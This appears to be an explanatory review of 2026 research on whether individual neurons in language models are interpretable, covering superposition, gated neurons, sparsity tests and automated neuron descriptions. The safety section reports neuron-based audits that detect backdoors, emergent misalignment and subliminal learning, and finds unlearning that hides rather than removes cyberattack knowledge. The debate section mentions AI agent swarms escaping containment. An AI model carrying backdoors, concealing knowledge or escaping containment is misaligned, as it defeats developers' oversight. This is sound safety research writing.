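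This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need tangled neurons to perform well, but weaker evidence against superposition as a general principle. In the 2022 toy model, networks with fewer dimensions than features ignored the less important features instead of mixing them when the features weren't sparse enough. The experiment also changed the architecture, so it can't show by itself what the original neurons were doing. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons through training. They seemed to have expanded into closely related concepts. Cammarata argues that architectural problems overfilled the later layers and that weak interpretability tools made those layers look incoherent.

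Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), but Cammarata had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

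The weakness of the idea is that people can connect almost any two concepts by a chain of associations once they know both. The idea would be more convincing if researchers could predict a neuron's later responses from its earlier ones, or show that neurons combine related concepts much more often than chance would.

Another study of image networks, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compares neurons with principal components in the classifier AlexNet and finds that neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's explanation could also apply to it.

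### The two poles of a gated neuron

The neurons in most recent language models are slightly more complicated than those in the early transformers. Each has two sets of input weights, called gate and up, and its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the vector that the MLP reads from the residual stream. The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. SiLU is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and never falls below about −0.28. The neuron can therefore be strongly active only when the gate's input is positive, or "open", but the sign of its activation can go either way:

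| Gate input | Up input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

Researchers call a neuron's positive and negative activations its two poles. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream at the positive pole and subtracts it at the negative pole. The poles can respond to different texts, so a researcher who describes them together may see a mixture even when each pole has a clear meaning.

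Treating the poles separately is reasonable, but it makes neurons look simpler. If 90% of poles had a single function, and a neuron's two poles were independent in this respect, only 81% of neurons would have a single function at each pole, and those two functions could still be unrelated. In the toy model, the simplest form of superposition was a pair of features in opposite directions along one dimension. A neuron with two unrelated poles would have the same structure, so interpretable poles don't rule out superposition even within an MLP layer.

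### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Earlier measurements of language-model neurons had been discouraging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata reports much better results for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

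The 90% figure depends heavily on how one counts. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It could be counted as representing one concept or several, depending on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one concept. When Cammarata looked more closely at smaller samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The tools can also make a neuron seem more arbitrary than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things partly because it often detected that "boat" was about to come next, while the tool used only the preceding text.

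Cammarata accepts that the percentage is only a rough indication and says the essay includes one mainly because early reviewers wanted a number. Elhage and colleagues had already lost confidence in a similar measure because of weak activations. The rater in the 2023 study also saw weak activations, in a model with only 512 neurons. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between 0 out of 14 and 90% is due to better tools, larger models or a more lenient standard.

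### Testing the neurons of Qwen3.6

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published much firmer evidence on November 10 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

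The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats, which would lower the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens by about 6%. This is a small effect for such a large cut, though, as with the GPT-4 dictionaries, a modest rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute.

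Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This matters for interpretation because strong activations are the easiest to describe. If the model works almost as well without the confusing weak activations, researchers lose less by ignoring them.

Tigges and colleagues next looked at what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tracing connections is a better way to judge whether a neuron has a single role than comparing the texts that activate it, because it depends less on someone's idea of a single concept. The researchers still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

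AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. To test the descriptions, researchers had a judge model use each one to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone. New passages written from the descriptions also activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

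### Why random text is an easy comparison

Almost no random passage mentions Colorado, so a judge could do well with the description "Colorado", "American states" or perhaps even "geography", and the test would hardly distinguish between them. A harder test would use passages about Wyoming or Denver, or passages that mention Colorado but don't activate the neuron. Gao and colleagues had found the same problem with automated scores for SAE latents.

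High accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also flag 495 others, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct. The simulation test is more demanding because the prediction has to be right for individual tokens and restore something the model uses.

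The kind of text used for testing may matter as much as the comparison. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar documents are not enough. The post suggests also testing them on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strange tokens and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It proposes a useful minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

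### Larger models use more neurons

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

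| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The model that Tigges and colleagues used was also a favourable case. They left its shared expert untouched, and when this is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, which is above the 7.8% that the original result suggests but below every share reported for Gemma 3.

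The router may explain part of this, because it sends each expert only some of the tokens, and a neuron can look specialised if it never receives the rest. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

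The circuit for one particular distinction in Gemma 3 27B could be much smaller than 286,000 neurons, which is how many the model needs to predict the next token almost as well as before. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had shown this before the essay appeared. In 2024, it generated descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These descriptions scored slightly better than human ones on its automated measure (0.61 against 0.55). In late 2025, Transluce researchers traced circuits through neurons.

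Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used this to build a method for tracing circuits without a dictionary. This conflicts with Marks and colleagues' finding that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of SAE features, but their comparison used a very small model and somewhat favoured the SAEs.

### What neurons write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens to find which words each neuron's output vector promotes. Most descriptions of neurons instead cover what activates them.

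One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John". It is active for prompts about a password-cracking tool, where the answer is "John the Ripper", and about the author of the fourth Gospel, where the answer is "John". Its gate is open only for negative activations, so its effect comes from the reverse of its output vector. An automated description of what activates the neuron, of the kind Transluce produced, doesn't mention John.

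Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Neurons that seem polysemantic from their inputs may therefore be much more consistent in their outputs. However, the Jacobian lens could miss a second concept that can't be expressed as a single token.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This is surprising because research with crosscoders had found feature directions that changed considerably from layer to layer. If the result holds up, researchers could compare neurons in different layers without learning a new set of features for each layer.

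Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that models store facts across many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread out and still be interpretable, though a complete explanation of how a model stores a single fact may be long.

### Neurons in safety work

Many SAE latents looked readable but did poorly in practical tests, which raises the question of whether readable neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on detection, steering and auditing in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed direction to the residual stream when the context activates it. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked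 neurons for a concept using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they promote. This requires no labelled examples or further training.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also failed to beat trained probes. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods, a better result than SAE latents achieved in *AxBench*. However, the two studies used different tests, so only a direct comparison could show whether neurons are better.

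To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They tested models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had acquired a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, which is called subliminal learning. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that neurons had learned in pre-training, as the work on persona latents had also suggested. Like OpenAI's persona study, this method needs the original model, so it suits audits of fine-tuning runs better than audits of models with no earlier version.

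In a last experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined unlearning, which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They tested public models that developers had trained to forget material on cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge through something like a backdoor instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. If a developer releases such a model's weights, someone else might recover the knowledge.

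### The debate in autumn 2026

Cammarata's 26,000-word essay drew attention well beyond interpretability research, and one admirer described it as the most important AI paper of the year. It drew this attention partly because it followed a summer in which swarms of AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, and the industry wanted better ways to oversee its models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's CEO was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

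Other researchers were much less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

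The description "a hunch" was fairer in October than it is now, because Tigges and colleagues have since published systematic tests. The objection that readable parts don't amount to an explanation is harder to answer. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John" does little to help an auditor explain why a model deceived a user if thousands of other neurons were active and the deception depended on how they combined. Weight-sparse models address this problem by limiting the number of connections, but ordinary models have no such limit.

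Cammarata concedes some of this, telling *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken the claims too far, that they are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. A follow-up to the sparsity study is due to test the 90% estimate directly by labelling neurons.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Cammarata's argument is about neurons, which can be interpretable even when the residual stream holds features in superposition. In the pentagon example from the 2022 toy model, each of the five output units represents exactly one feature, but their input is a two-dimensional vector that holds all five features in superposition.

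Real models have far more neurons than residual stream dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 458,752 neurons and 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If even a twentieth of these neurons write distinct concepts, the stream has to represent about 23,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, which is superposition by definition. Alternatively, most neurons could write combinations of a few thousand shared directions, but that would fit badly with the claim that neurons represent things as specific as the *Titanic*.

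Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for this combination of MLP neurons without superposition and a residual stream with it. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do because every layer has to use it. Superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer active parts in a model's MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition should produce more. This is the most direct evidence, although it depends on how well VPD identifies the true parts.

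As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses, superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, and Cammarata may be right that it was the wrong one for InceptionV1. But even if so, individual dimensions of the residual stream would not become readable, and the weights that connect neurons through it would still contain interference.

Attention heads are particularly difficult to explain because they read from and write to the residual stream without neurons. To explain why a head attends to "Sally", researchers still need to divide the stream at both positions into meaningful directions. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors keep their meaning from layer to layer. If so, those vectors might serve as a ready-made dictionary of such directions. But they would cover only what the MLPs have written, and the stream also contains the token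 embeddings and the output of every earlier head.
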